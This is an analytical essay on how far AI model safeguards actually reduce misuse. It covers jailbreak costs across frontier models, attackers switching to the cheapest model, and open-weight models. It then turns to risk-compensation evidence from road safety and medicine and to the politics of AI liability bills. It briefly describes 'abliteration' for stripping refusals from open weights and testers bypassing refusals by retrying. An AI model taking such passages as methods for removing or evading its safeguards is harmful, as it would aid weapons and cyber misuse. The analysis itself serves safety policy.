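FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as companies released new models. Another comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security company Gray Swan, covers models up to November 2026. It estimates how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a weapon. For biological weapons, the rate was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4% and 5.7%. One successful attempt is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these rates can't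 show whether the gap has narrowed since July.

### What one developer can change

Suppose an attacker knows what each model costs to break and chooses the cheapest one that can do the job. If breaking model $i$ costs $c_i$, the attacker pays

$$C=\min_{i\,\in\,\text{models able to do the task}} c_i.$$

The table applies this to FAR.AI's cyber estimates. It treats $14,200 as the actual cost of breaking Fable 5 and Sol, although that figure is only a minimum.

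| Change | Attacker's cost if all four models can do the task | Attacker's cost if only Fable 5 can |
|---|---|---|
| None | $206 | $14,200 |
| Anthropic makes Fable 5 ten times harder to break | $206 | $142,000 |
| SpaceXAI makes Grok as hard to break as Fable 5 | $581 | $14,200 |
| SpaceXAI and Google both do this | $14,200 | $14,200 |

Anthropic's safeguards, however good, can't make an ordinary task harder for this attacker. But if only Fable 5 can do the task, the difficulty depends entirely on those safeguards. As other developers catch up, tasks move from the last column to the middle one, and Anthropic's safeguards matter less.

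Real attackers are less well informed than this, so a strong safeguard on a popular model still prevents some misuse. Suppose 1,000 people ask one chatbot for help with an attack, and it refuses them all. If 300 give up and 700 get help elsewhere, the safeguard has cut successful misuse by 30%. The developer could truthfully report that the safeguard blocked every attempt, and a reader might conclude that it had prevented all 1,000 attacks.

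### Open-weight models

Even if all four companies had equally strong safeguards, an attacker could instead download a model whose weights are public. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer restrict or withdraw the model, or see who is using it. One way users remove such a model's refusals is "abliteration", which means finding the internal activity that leads the model to refuse and editing the weights to suppress it.

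FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for the four hosted models. That result is less reassuring because, in *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, almost every time.

The public's main protection from open-weight models is that they are less capable than the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated the gap by finding the earlier closed model that performed about as well as each open one. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

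AISI considers the simulated attack result weaker evidence because it ran fewer tests of that kind. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI's testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. AISI cautioned that its estimate doesn't show whether open models will match them as quickly. In July, AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot was about to publish, performed well below the newest closed models at cyber tasks.

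Open models may also catch up by learning from closed ones. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If this is true, Fable's safeguards may have done little to prevent it, because even harmless answers can help train a rival model.

### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

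An open-weight developer can still leave dangerous knowledge out of a model, so users have less to unlock. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed cybersecurity-related material from the model's training data and from the simulated environments in which the model practiced tasks. It aimed to make the model worse at finding and exploiting software flaws while keeping its general programming skill.

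The filtering had a modest effect. In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the filtered model scored 81% and an unfiltered version 90.5% (InternetUA, *Щоб не озброїти хакерів*, 2026). The previous model had scored 33% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). Without filtering, the score would have risen by 57.5 percentage points, so the filtering prevented about a sixth of the increase. Someone who heard only that Moonshot had reduced the model's hacking ability might think the new model was less dangerous than the old one, when it was much better at hacking.

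A likely reason is that finding flaws in code takes much the same skill as writing and repairing code, and Moonshot wanted to keep that skill. Filtering may work better for subjects that depend more on specialized facts, such as how to handle a particular virus. In either case, someone with suitable data could try to train the missing knowledge back in, as AISI warned about the protein models it studied.

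### The adaptation buffer

The UK AI Security Institute doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, because weaker developers eventually catch up. Better algorithms and cheaper computing keep lowering the cost of building a model with any given ability. As more developers can afford to build one, it becomes harder to ensure that all these models have good safeguards.

The Institute argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can still provide time to prepare. An "adaptation buffer" is the time between when defenders know about or expect a capability and when malicious people can use it in practice. During that time, governments can strengthen their rules and defenders can use the capability themselves, for example to find and fix software flaws.

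The buffer ends when attackers find any practical way to use the capability. If $T_J$ is the time until a usable jailbreak of the leading model spreads, and $T_O$ is the time until an equally capable model without effective safeguards appears, the buffer lasts

$$T=\min(T_J,T_O).$$

Suppose an equally capable open-weight model will appear five months after a leading model is released. Safeguards that hold for two months provide a two-month buffer, and strengthening them to last five months would add three more. Making them last two years would add nothing further against attackers who can run the open model. If the gap in cyber ability between open-weight and leading models remains four to seven months, even perfect safeguards on the leading models could provide a buffer of only about that length.

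A few months is enough to fix many known software flaws, but probably not to replace old equipment in hospitals or power stations. Defenders also need the best models during these months, and safeguards that block their work waste some of that time. So OpenAI's plan to give vetted defenders the fuller version of Astra makes sense.

People must also know that the protection is temporary. If a developer says that its safeguards will probably delay attackers by about six months, a hospital knows roughly how long it has to prepare, but it may see no reason to hurry if the developer says that the safeguards have dealt with the danger. The same safeguard could therefore do more good if the developer describes it more modestly.

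### "Other models can do this too"

Substitution also lets developers whose safeguards are broken reply that the attacker gained nothing new, as Anthropic did over Fable 5. This can be fair, since uplift depends on what else is available. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a scale for jailbreaks that, like Anthropic's draft, includes capability gain. The industry will therefore need to agree on which comparisons are fair.

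A fair comparison uses tools that attackers can get. A model that only vetted customers can use doesn't count, and a rival with strong safeguards counts only to the extent that attackers can break them. An alternative tool should also let attackers do the same task with similar skill, time and money. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the cheaper model didn't get as far. The comparison should also cover everything a jailbreak could unlock, not just the published examples.

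OpenAI fairly carefully compared gpt-oss, an open-weight model, with existing models before releasing it in August 2025. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, because attackers could do the same. This version performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the High threshold. OpenAI also compared it with other open-weight models. That comparison is a better guide to uplift because attackers could already download those models.

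Moonshot used a weaker comparison for K3.1 Pro. Its stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would raise the upper limit of AI's cyber abilities. An open-weight model can meet that standard and still help attackers a great deal, because the more capable models are closed and some have strong safeguards.

The argument also fails when several developers use it. In the cyber example, fixing Grok's safeguards alone would raise the attacker's cost by $375, because the attacker would switch to Gemini. Fixing Gemini's alone would not raise it, because Grok is already cheaper. Fixing both would raise it by about $14,000. SpaceXAI and Google could each truthfully say that its own weak safeguards make little difference, although an attacker pays so little only because both developers' safeguards are weak.

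Small increases can add up in a similar way. Suppose each new model makes attackers 10% more capable than the best model before it did. Each developer can call its contribution small, but after ten releases attackers are about 2.6 times as capable. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools in OpenAI's High threshold for biology, prevents this problem because it measures the total increase.

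### Whether frameworks let developers follow weaker rivals

Some safety frameworks explicitly take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI's lets it lower its requirements in response to a less careful rival, but two of the conditions are weaker than they sound. OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival, but if the rival's model costs $206 to break, safeguards that cost $300 to break would be enough. It must also avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk, but if attackers always choose the model that is cheapest to break, lowering the cost of breaking OpenAI's from $14,200 to $300 wouldn't change that risk. The risk condition restrains OpenAI only if OpenAI counts the people who would try its model first and give up after a refusal. The requirement to announce the change may be the more useful protection, because the public would at least know that the safeguards had become weaker.

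Anthropic's current policy has no exact equivalent, but it lets the company consider competitors when weighing a model's risks against its benefits. The company needs extra approval if its case relies heavily on competitors. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was more open-ended: the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

Such clauses are defensible. Strict safeguards annoy legitimate users, and if a rival offers the same abilities without safeguards, the stricter company may lose customers without stopping many attackers. But the clauses could lower standards across the industry. If every careful developer promises only to do better than the most careless one, which may have promised nothing, they can all weaken their safeguards to just above its level.

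FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard for all developers, which requires a model to withstand common jailbreaks using defenses that other companies have publicly described and already use. A developer that fell short would therefore struggle to argue that better protection was impossible. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard for the AI systems they buy, which would give developers with weaker safeguards a commercial reason to improve. That could help with hosted models such as Grok and Gemini, but it would do much less about open-weight models, whose users can switch off many of the defenses it relies on.

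## Risk compensation: what road safety and medicine show

Even if every developer had good safeguards, those safeguards might reduce harm less than expected, because people sometimes take more risk when they feel better protected. Researchers call this risk compensation and have studied it mostly in drivers, cyclists and patients. If the effect is large enough, partial protection can be worse than none.

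### Peltzman's 1975 argument

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns, and other safety features (Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023). Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without these devices, but the economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that the devices had not reduced deaths at all.

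The engineers had assumed that people would drive a safer car in the same way as their old one. Peltzman thought that drivers trade safety against what he called "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and so on. A textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, turns this into a small model. Let $x$ be the driver's accident risk, $y$ the driving intensity, and $S$ the safety of the car, with

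$$y = Sx.$$

A safer car allows more intensity for the same risk. The driver likes intensity and dislikes risk, so the chapter gives the driver a utility of $(1-x)^c y^d$, where $c$ and $d$ reflect how much each matters. Substituting for $y$ gives $S^d(1-x)^c x^d$. Since $S$ only multiplies the whole expression, it has no effect on the best choice of risk, which is

$$x^*=\frac{d}{c+d}.$$

With $c=d$, the driver accepts an accident risk of 50% in any car (the numbers are unrealistically high to make the graphs readable). If the car becomes twice as safe, the driver doubles the intensity and the risk stays at 50%, rather than falling to 25% as an engineer would expect.

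The offset is complete in this example because of the utility function chosen. A different function would give a partial offset, so the model explains why a sensible person might compensate but can't predict by how much.

Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the regulations, compared it with the actual rate, and found no benefit. Over time, deaths among car occupants had fallen, but pedestrian deaths and nonfatal accidents had risen, as one would expect if people were driving less carefully. This pattern did not appear in comparisons between places instead of years. Peltzman was still most confident of his main result, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

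### Criticisms of the study

Peltzman's conclusion depended on his estimate of how many people would have died without the regulations. Joksch reconstructed the equations behind that estimate and found them too unstable for prediction (Joksch and Peltzman, *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, 1976, which includes Peltzman's reply). Joksch also thought Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) argued that Peltzman had ignored data showing that the regulations worked.

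Later researchers got very different answers by changing the model or the data. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, found that Peltzman's result was quite sensitive to reasonable changes in the model. They estimated that the standards saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

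In a later interview, Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. But he defended the theory and said that the remaining debate was about how large the response is in specific cases. That seems right, since few of the later findings support a full offset but some show drivers compensating.

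### The offset fraction

Let $E$ be the reduction in harm that engineers expect if nobody changes their behavior, and let $A$ be the actual reduction. The offset fraction $k$ is the share of the expected benefit that behavior cancels:

$$k = 1-\frac{A}{E}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A=(1-k)E.$$

If engineering alone would cut deaths by 20%, the result depends on $k$ as follows:

| Offset fraction | Net effect on deaths |
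|---|---|
| 0 | 20% fewer |
| 25% | 15% fewer |
| 100% | No change |
| 125% | 5% more |

The offset can also be negative if the protection reminds people of the danger and makes them more careful. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) allows for this with a neutral term, "human behavior feedback", for the same quantity with the sign reversed.

A small change in behavior can produce a large offset when the protection is weak. Suppose a device makes each accident 20% less deadly, and drivers then have 6.25% more accidents. Deaths fall to $0.8\times1.0625=0.85$ of their old level, so a quarter of the benefit has gone. If drivers had 25% more accidents, all of it would go. In general, a measure that blocks a share $e$ of the harm stops helping once exposure to the danger has grown by a factor of

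$$\frac{1}{1-e}.$$

For a measure that blocks 99% of the harm, that factor is 100. The same arithmetic gives the break-even share for releasing a model.

### Seat-belt laws

Seat belts provide a fairly clean test of risk compensation, because a belt protects the people in the car but can affect pedestrians and cyclists only by changing how people drive. If belts make drivers careless, more people outside cars should die. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) looked for this effect in data on the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Nearly all of them adopted belt laws during that period, at different times.

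Cohen and Einav found that seat belt use reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them. Each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year. In a simple comparison, places with more belt use also had more deaths outside cars, which seemed to confirm Peltzman's theory. But people may buckle up because the roads are dangerous, which would produce the same correlation. Cohen and Einav therefore compared each state with itself over time, and used only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused.

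Government officials expected that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav expected 1,500 to 3,000. Putting these numbers into the formula gives an offset of 46% to 73%. But if drivers had become more careless, more pedestrians should have died, and Cohen and Einav found no clear sign of that. The official estimate may have been too high, in which case the formula would count an error in the engineering estimate as a change in behavior.

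Cohen and Einav did find one result consistent with risk compensation. In one version of their analysis, laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt were associated with about 9% more deaths outside cars. They called this a puzzle. Even if the effect was real, it was small in absolute terms, because about 5,000 people a year died outside cars and 35,000 inside them. The extra deaths would have offset about a fifth of the lives saved.

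Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, replicated these results and extended the data to 2019. They found that the stricter laws cut deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%, and most of their estimates showed no effect on deaths outside cars. The puzzling increase was no longer statistically significant once they included the later years. However, when they gave populous states more weight, several estimates suggested that deaths outside cars rose after states moved from weaker to stricter laws. The offset for belts is probably small but may not be zero.

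*What if Everything We Know About Highway Safety is Wrong?* (Semmens and Kresich, 1987), which is skeptical of safety rules, cites a less reassuring study of deaths after Britain's seat belt law. Driver deaths fell by 18%, but pedestrian deaths rose by 8% and cyclist deaths by 13%. The study compared deaths before and after the law in one country, so something else may have caused part of the change.

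### Brakes, airbags and racing cars

Drivers seem to compensate more for better brakes. In a trial in Munich, researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. The brakes made some types of crash rarer and others more common, but the total did not change. The added crashes were less severe than the prevented ones, so Science Serving Society judged that the brakes still reduced harm, but by less than expected. In another experiment, drivers whose cars could accelerate faster pulled out into smaller gaps in oncoming traffic. The faster acceleration could have given them an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but they gave up 0.37 seconds of it, or 74%.

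Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State, some of whom switched to cars with airbags or antilock brakes. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, which they took as a sign that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. This is weak evidence that drivers offset the devices' full benefit. The sample contained only 32 accidents with a possible or evident injury, too few to detect a moderate benefit. Airbags also don't prevent collisions, so if they had made drivers careless, collisions should have increased, but the study found no significant increase.

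The clearest cases of risk compensation come from professional racing. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) used records from NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where researchers can observe the same drivers on the same tracks as the cars get safer. The data cover 1972 to 1993, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, but total injuries still fell, so the recklessness offset only part of the safety gain. In Formula One, the offset may have been complete for a while. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* found that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 did not, on average, change the number of driver casualties.

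Racing also shows that the harm can move to other people. NASCAR later required drivers to wear a head and neck restraint, which almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers. But *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found that the requirement led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk. An offset fraction calculated only from injuries to drivers would have missed this added risk.

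### Bicycle helmets

The case for compensation is much weaker for cyclists. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Two supported the idea that helmets lead to riskier cycling, eighteen did not, and three had mixed results. Both supporting studies came from the same laboratory, according to a passage of the review quoted by BHSI, a helmet-safety group. Ten studies found that helmet wearers cycled more safely, though cautious people may be more likely to wear a helmet.

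A well-known experiment suggests that a feeling of safety can still matter. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those with the helmet took more risks in a laboratory task, although it had nothing to protect them from. If this result is reliable, people can respond to protection that is irrelevant to the risk they are taking. But the participants were not cycling. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, also complained that others in the field had uncritically cited a false conclusion about helmets.

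### Drugs that prevent HIV

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a drug treatment that people take to avoid catching HIV. Some doctors feared that its users would stop using condoms. The evidence is divided, as *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* explains. One review of 18 studies found no link between PrEP and riskier sex. But most of those studies were randomized trials whose participants knew they might be taking a placebo, which gave them good reason to stay careful. Another review covered 16 studies of men who have sex with men, in which the participants knew they were taking the real drug. Most of those studies found more sex without condoms, judging by what the men reported or by rates of other sexually transmitted infections.

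The response also differs between groups. Ortblad, Stalter and colleagues (2019), in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation Following PrEP Initiation*, studied heterosexual couples in Kenya and Uganda in which one partner had HIV, and found no increase in risky sex. Manguro, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Increased condom use among key populations using oral PrEP in Kenya*, found that condom use went up. *Low use of condom and high STI incidence* reported that condom use fell among 110 PrEP users at a clinic in Madrid, while their drug use and number of partners stayed about the same.

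Even a large fall in condom use is unlikely to cancel PrEP's protection against HIV. *Questioning risk compensation*, a Danish study, estimates that PrEP is more than 99% effective, so a user who takes it properly would need about 100 times as much exposure to return to the original risk. But PrEP doesn't protect against gonorrhea or syphilis, and a user who gives up condoms loses their protection against both. The offset can therefore be negligible for HIV but well above zero for a patient's overall health.

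### When people compensate

People can respond only to protection they know about. Few drivers know that there are steel beams inside their car doors, so riskier driving must offset almost none of the beams' benefit. Drivers also seem to compensate very little for seat belts, even though they put them on themselves. One likely reason is that a belt does nothing until there is a crash, while better brakes change how the car handles on every trip and let an impatient driver go faster. Racing drivers, who have the most to gain from speed, clearly compensate.

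Who pays for the harm also matters. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) found that car insurance led to more traffic deaths, presumably because insured drivers pay less for the accidents they cause.

The closest road-safety parallel to false assurance is the painted crosswalk. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians in 400 marked crosswalks and 31 in 400 unmarked ones. More people used the marked crosswalks, but each pedestrian there was still about twice as likely to be hit. Science Serving Society suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful, though some of the marked crossings may have been more dangerous to begin with.

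The danger in such cases comes from the gap between real and perceived protection. Suppose people's riskier behavior offsets a quarter of the protection they *think* they have. If a measure cuts harm by 20% and they know it, the net cut is 15%. If it cuts harm by only 4% but they believe the figure is 20%, their behavior still adds back 5 points, and harm rises by 1%. The offset grows from 25% to 125% of the real protection, even though people respond just as strongly to the protection they perceive.

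### From drivers to AI developers

Drivers who speed put their own lives at risk, while a developer that releases a model too early mostly endangers other people. This difference could make developers compensate more or less than drivers do. A company that cared little about harm to strangers might have released the model even without safeguards, so the safeguards would have little caution to remove. But developers also worry about lawsuits, bad publicity and government orders like the one that took Fable 5 off the market. If those worries are holding a company back, safeguards that merely look adequate could remove them.

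Developers would also compensate differently. They would release a stronger model, or give the public an ability they had kept for selected customers, rather than use a model carelessly. Companies announce this in advance in their safety frameworks, which let them release a dangerous model once they judge the safeguards good enough. An offset doesn't prove that the safeguard was a mistake, because the added risk can bring benefits that make it worthwhile. Peltzman's drivers arrived sooner, and a released model is useful to many people.

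We can't infer from the driving studies how large the offset is for developers, or whether there is one. Cohen and Einav could compare dozens of states over 15 years, with tens of thousands of deaths a year. There are only a few leading AI developers, and each new model usually differs from the last in both its abilities and its safeguards. Drivers can learn from near misses that they have been too bold, but a developer may get no warning, because the worst misuse might not happen for years and then kill thousands of people at once. Attackers also look for weaknesses in a safeguard, so its protection can shrink even if the developer is as careful as before.

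These studies also do not show that regulators relax when a product looks safer. Drivers and PrEP users respond to their own protection, while a regulator would be responding to a company's. The nearest comparison is a claim that motorists pass closer to cyclists who wear helmets. *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* re-analyzed the original data and did not find this, but the data came from a single cyclist, and overtaking a bicycle is a very different decision from writing a law.

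The comparison works best for potential victims. A bank that puts off fixing its software because it believes AI models refuse to help hackers is much like a pedestrian who trusts a painted crosswalk. Both bear much of the risk themselves and can't easily check how well the protection works.

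## Whether visible protection weakens pressure for regulation

Economists and political scientists have studied whether companies that look careful face less pressure for regulation. Most of this work is on environmental policy, where companies often promise to clean up voluntarily in the hope of avoiding a law. The results are mixed, and the short history of AI legislation has examples on both sides.

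### How a voluntary measure can head off a law

In an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), the political economist Neil Malhotra described a strategy in which a company exceeds legal requirements to convince citizens, activists and politicians that it is solving the problem itself and that burdensome rules are unnecessary. Even if the measure convinces few people, it gives the company's lobbyists a respectable argument against a bill.

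Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled this as a kind of deterrence. Campaigning for a law is costly, so people will do it only if the law would improve things enough. In a simplified version of the idea, let $L$ be the harm a law would prevent, $V$ the harm that voluntary measures already prevent, and $K$ the cost of the campaign in the same units. If campaigns always succeed, people will campaign only when

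$$L-V>K.$$

Suppose a law would prevent 50 units of harm and campaigning for it would cost the public 20. The industry can avert the campaign by voluntarily preventing just over 30 units of harm. The public loses nothing, because the campaign would have left it with a net gain of 30. So replacing a law with a voluntary measure isn't always bad for the public.

But people decide whether to campaign based on how much protection they think they have. If the industry's measures prevent 10 units of harm and people believe they prevent 31, nobody campaigns, and the public ends up 20 units worse off than if people had campaigned. A weak safeguard gives the company the same political benefit as a strong one, as long as people can't tell them apart.

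Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew, which they measured by membership of conservation groups. This is evidence that pressure leads to voluntary measures, but it doesn't show that the measures then reduced the pressure.

Egorov and Harstad (2017) added time to the analysis in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*. In their model, a company that faces a regulator restrains itself to preempt public rules, while activists use boycotts to make such rules more likely. They point out that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Delay could be especially harmful in AI, where a rule adopted two years late may miss several generations of models.

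### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

The most relevant experiments are in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), which studied how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programs by companies. Relatively modest programs made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

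AI developers only partly meet that condition. Many have published safety frameworks, but their safeguards vary widely, and FAR.AI could break Grok's for $58. A careful developer may therefore find it hard to persuade officials that the industry has the problem under control.

Six experiments on climate policy better indicate the size of such effects. Researchers described a carbon tax and a much weaker "nudge" that would enroll households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. They varied either whether participants could choose the nudge as well as the tax, or which policy participants considered first.

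| Participants | Support for the tax alone, or considered first | Support when the nudge was also available, or came first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 survey respondents | 70% | 55% |
| A larger repeat of the same test | 72% | 63% |
| Respondents who read about the tax's costs | 45% | 26% |
| Alumni of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

The drop in the second row was not quite statistically significant, but the pooled effect across the climate experiments was clear, at 0.30 standard deviations. The alumni are the most interesting group because they showed the effect even though more than half of them had held jobs in which they influenced public policy.

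Participants could have supported both measures. To test whether they simply disliked doing two things at once, the researchers paired the tax with a nudge about retirement savings. Support for the tax stayed at about 44%, so a nudge apparently weakened support only when it seemed to address the same problem.

The last experiment tested whether telling people how little the nudge would do would restore support for the tax. Support for the tax was 70% among people who considered it first and 60% among those who considered the nudge first. When the researchers explained that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions, support for the tax was 72%. Support for the nudge hardly changed, at 79% compared with 82%. If people respond to AI safeguards the same way, developers could admit the safeguards' limits without making people think they are worthless.

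These choices were hypothetical, and people made them minutes after reading a short description. In a real debate over a law, opponents of the industry would have time to explain why the weaker measure was inadequate.

### Null results from geoengineering

Climate researchers have a similar worry about solar radiation management, or cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight away. People may care less about cutting emissions if they hear that technology could limit warming. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) tested this in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* and found no significant effect, as well as statistical evidence against a meaningfully large one.

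Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's design was fairly strong. They registered their plan in advance, recruited a representative sample of 2,284 Americans, and measured real-money donations to climate charities, clicks on petitions, and support for a carbon tax. A Facebook experiment on about 340,000 people also found little effect in either direction on support for an environmental group, except with extreme messengers or framings.

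Some studies found the opposite. In a German survey, people who learned about spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere were willing to pay more for carbon offsets. In an American sample, information about solar geoengineering raised support for a carbon tax among people with egalitarian and communitarian worldviews. Perhaps they concluded that climate change must be very serious if scientists were considering something so drastic.

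That could explain why the nudge experiments came out differently. Enrolling people in a green energy plan sounds easy and harmless, while dimming the sun sounds alarming. An announcement about AI safeguards can sound both reassuring and alarming. When OpenAI released Astra, it said publicly that the model had reached its highest danger level in cybersecurity and that the safeguards were sufficient. People who remember the danger may want more regulation, while those who remember the safeguards may want less, so even the direction of the effect isn't clear.

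### SB 1047 and the promises companies had already made

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to evaluate foreseeable risks before release and to be able to shut the models down. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener. The letter opened with the company's founding goal of creating safe AI for the benefit of humanity and its support for federal regulation.

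OpenAI argued that California's AI safety bill would slow innovation and drive talent away, and that the country needed a clear federal framework instead, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). A company with no safeguards could have made the same arguments, so they are weak evidence that safeguards helped to defeat the bill.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener argued that the bill's core requirements were reasonable because OpenAI had repeatedly and voluntarily committed to performing the safety evaluations involved. A company that has promised to do something can't easily say that a law requiring it would be unworkable. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill the following month, warning in his veto message that a law covering only the largest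 models could itself give the public a false sense of security.

In a letter to California the next year, OpenAI (2025) tried more clearly to use existing arrangements to lighten a rule. It asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or an agreement with CAISI. There is a reasonable case for this, since overlapping rules could create a lot of paperwork without making anyone safer. But a developer that signs a testing agreement with CAISI is promising access to its model, and the tests may show that the safeguards are weak.

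### SB 3444: liability protection for a published protocol

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, went much further by offering developers protection from lawsuits over catastrophes if they published certain safety documents. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Munis (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was backing the bill.

The text of the bill, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. A developer would not be liable if it:

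- had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model; and
- had published a report on its safety assessments at the time of release.

The bill set no minimum for how well the safeguards had to work. The protocol had to summarize them and explain how the developer assessed their effectiveness, but the developer could redact trade secrets. If a terrorist had used a jailbreak to get help with a biological weapon that killed 1,000 people, a developer that had published the required documents could still have avoided liability, even if its safeguards were easy to break. The victims' families would have had to show that the developer had acted recklessly or worse.

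The bill also had generous exceptions. A developer didn't need to publish anything for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify for protection by accepting the EU's requirements or signing a testing agreement with a federal agency, much as OpenAI had proposed in California. But the protection didn't cover every disaster. A developer could still have been liable for a billion-dollar cyberattack if a person directed the model throughout.

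Anat Lior, a law professor whom Munis interviewed, said that a company's liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on whether it was at fault. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly total protection in return for very little. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI said it supported the bill because it would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

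The prospect of liability gives a company a reason to strengthen its safeguards even when the public thinks they are adequate. If people are overconfident in the safeguards and have also lost the right to sue, the company has less reason to improve them. SB 3444 would have removed some of this incentive in the cases where a failure would do the most harm.

The proposal was unpopular. According to Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026), Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said the group had found that 90% of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The result warrants some caution because a campaign group ran the poll, and the question was about liability rather than safeguards.

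OpenAI retreated in May, when its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* She said that OpenAI had supported the bill as a step towards consistent national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on liability for an endorsement.

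This explanation is hard to accept, because the protection from liability was most of the bill. A developer had to publish the protocol and the report only if it wanted that protection. The bill's sponsor had described the bill as OpenAI's initiative. On May 22, the state senate sent it back to the Assignments committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page.

### When voluntary frameworks become law

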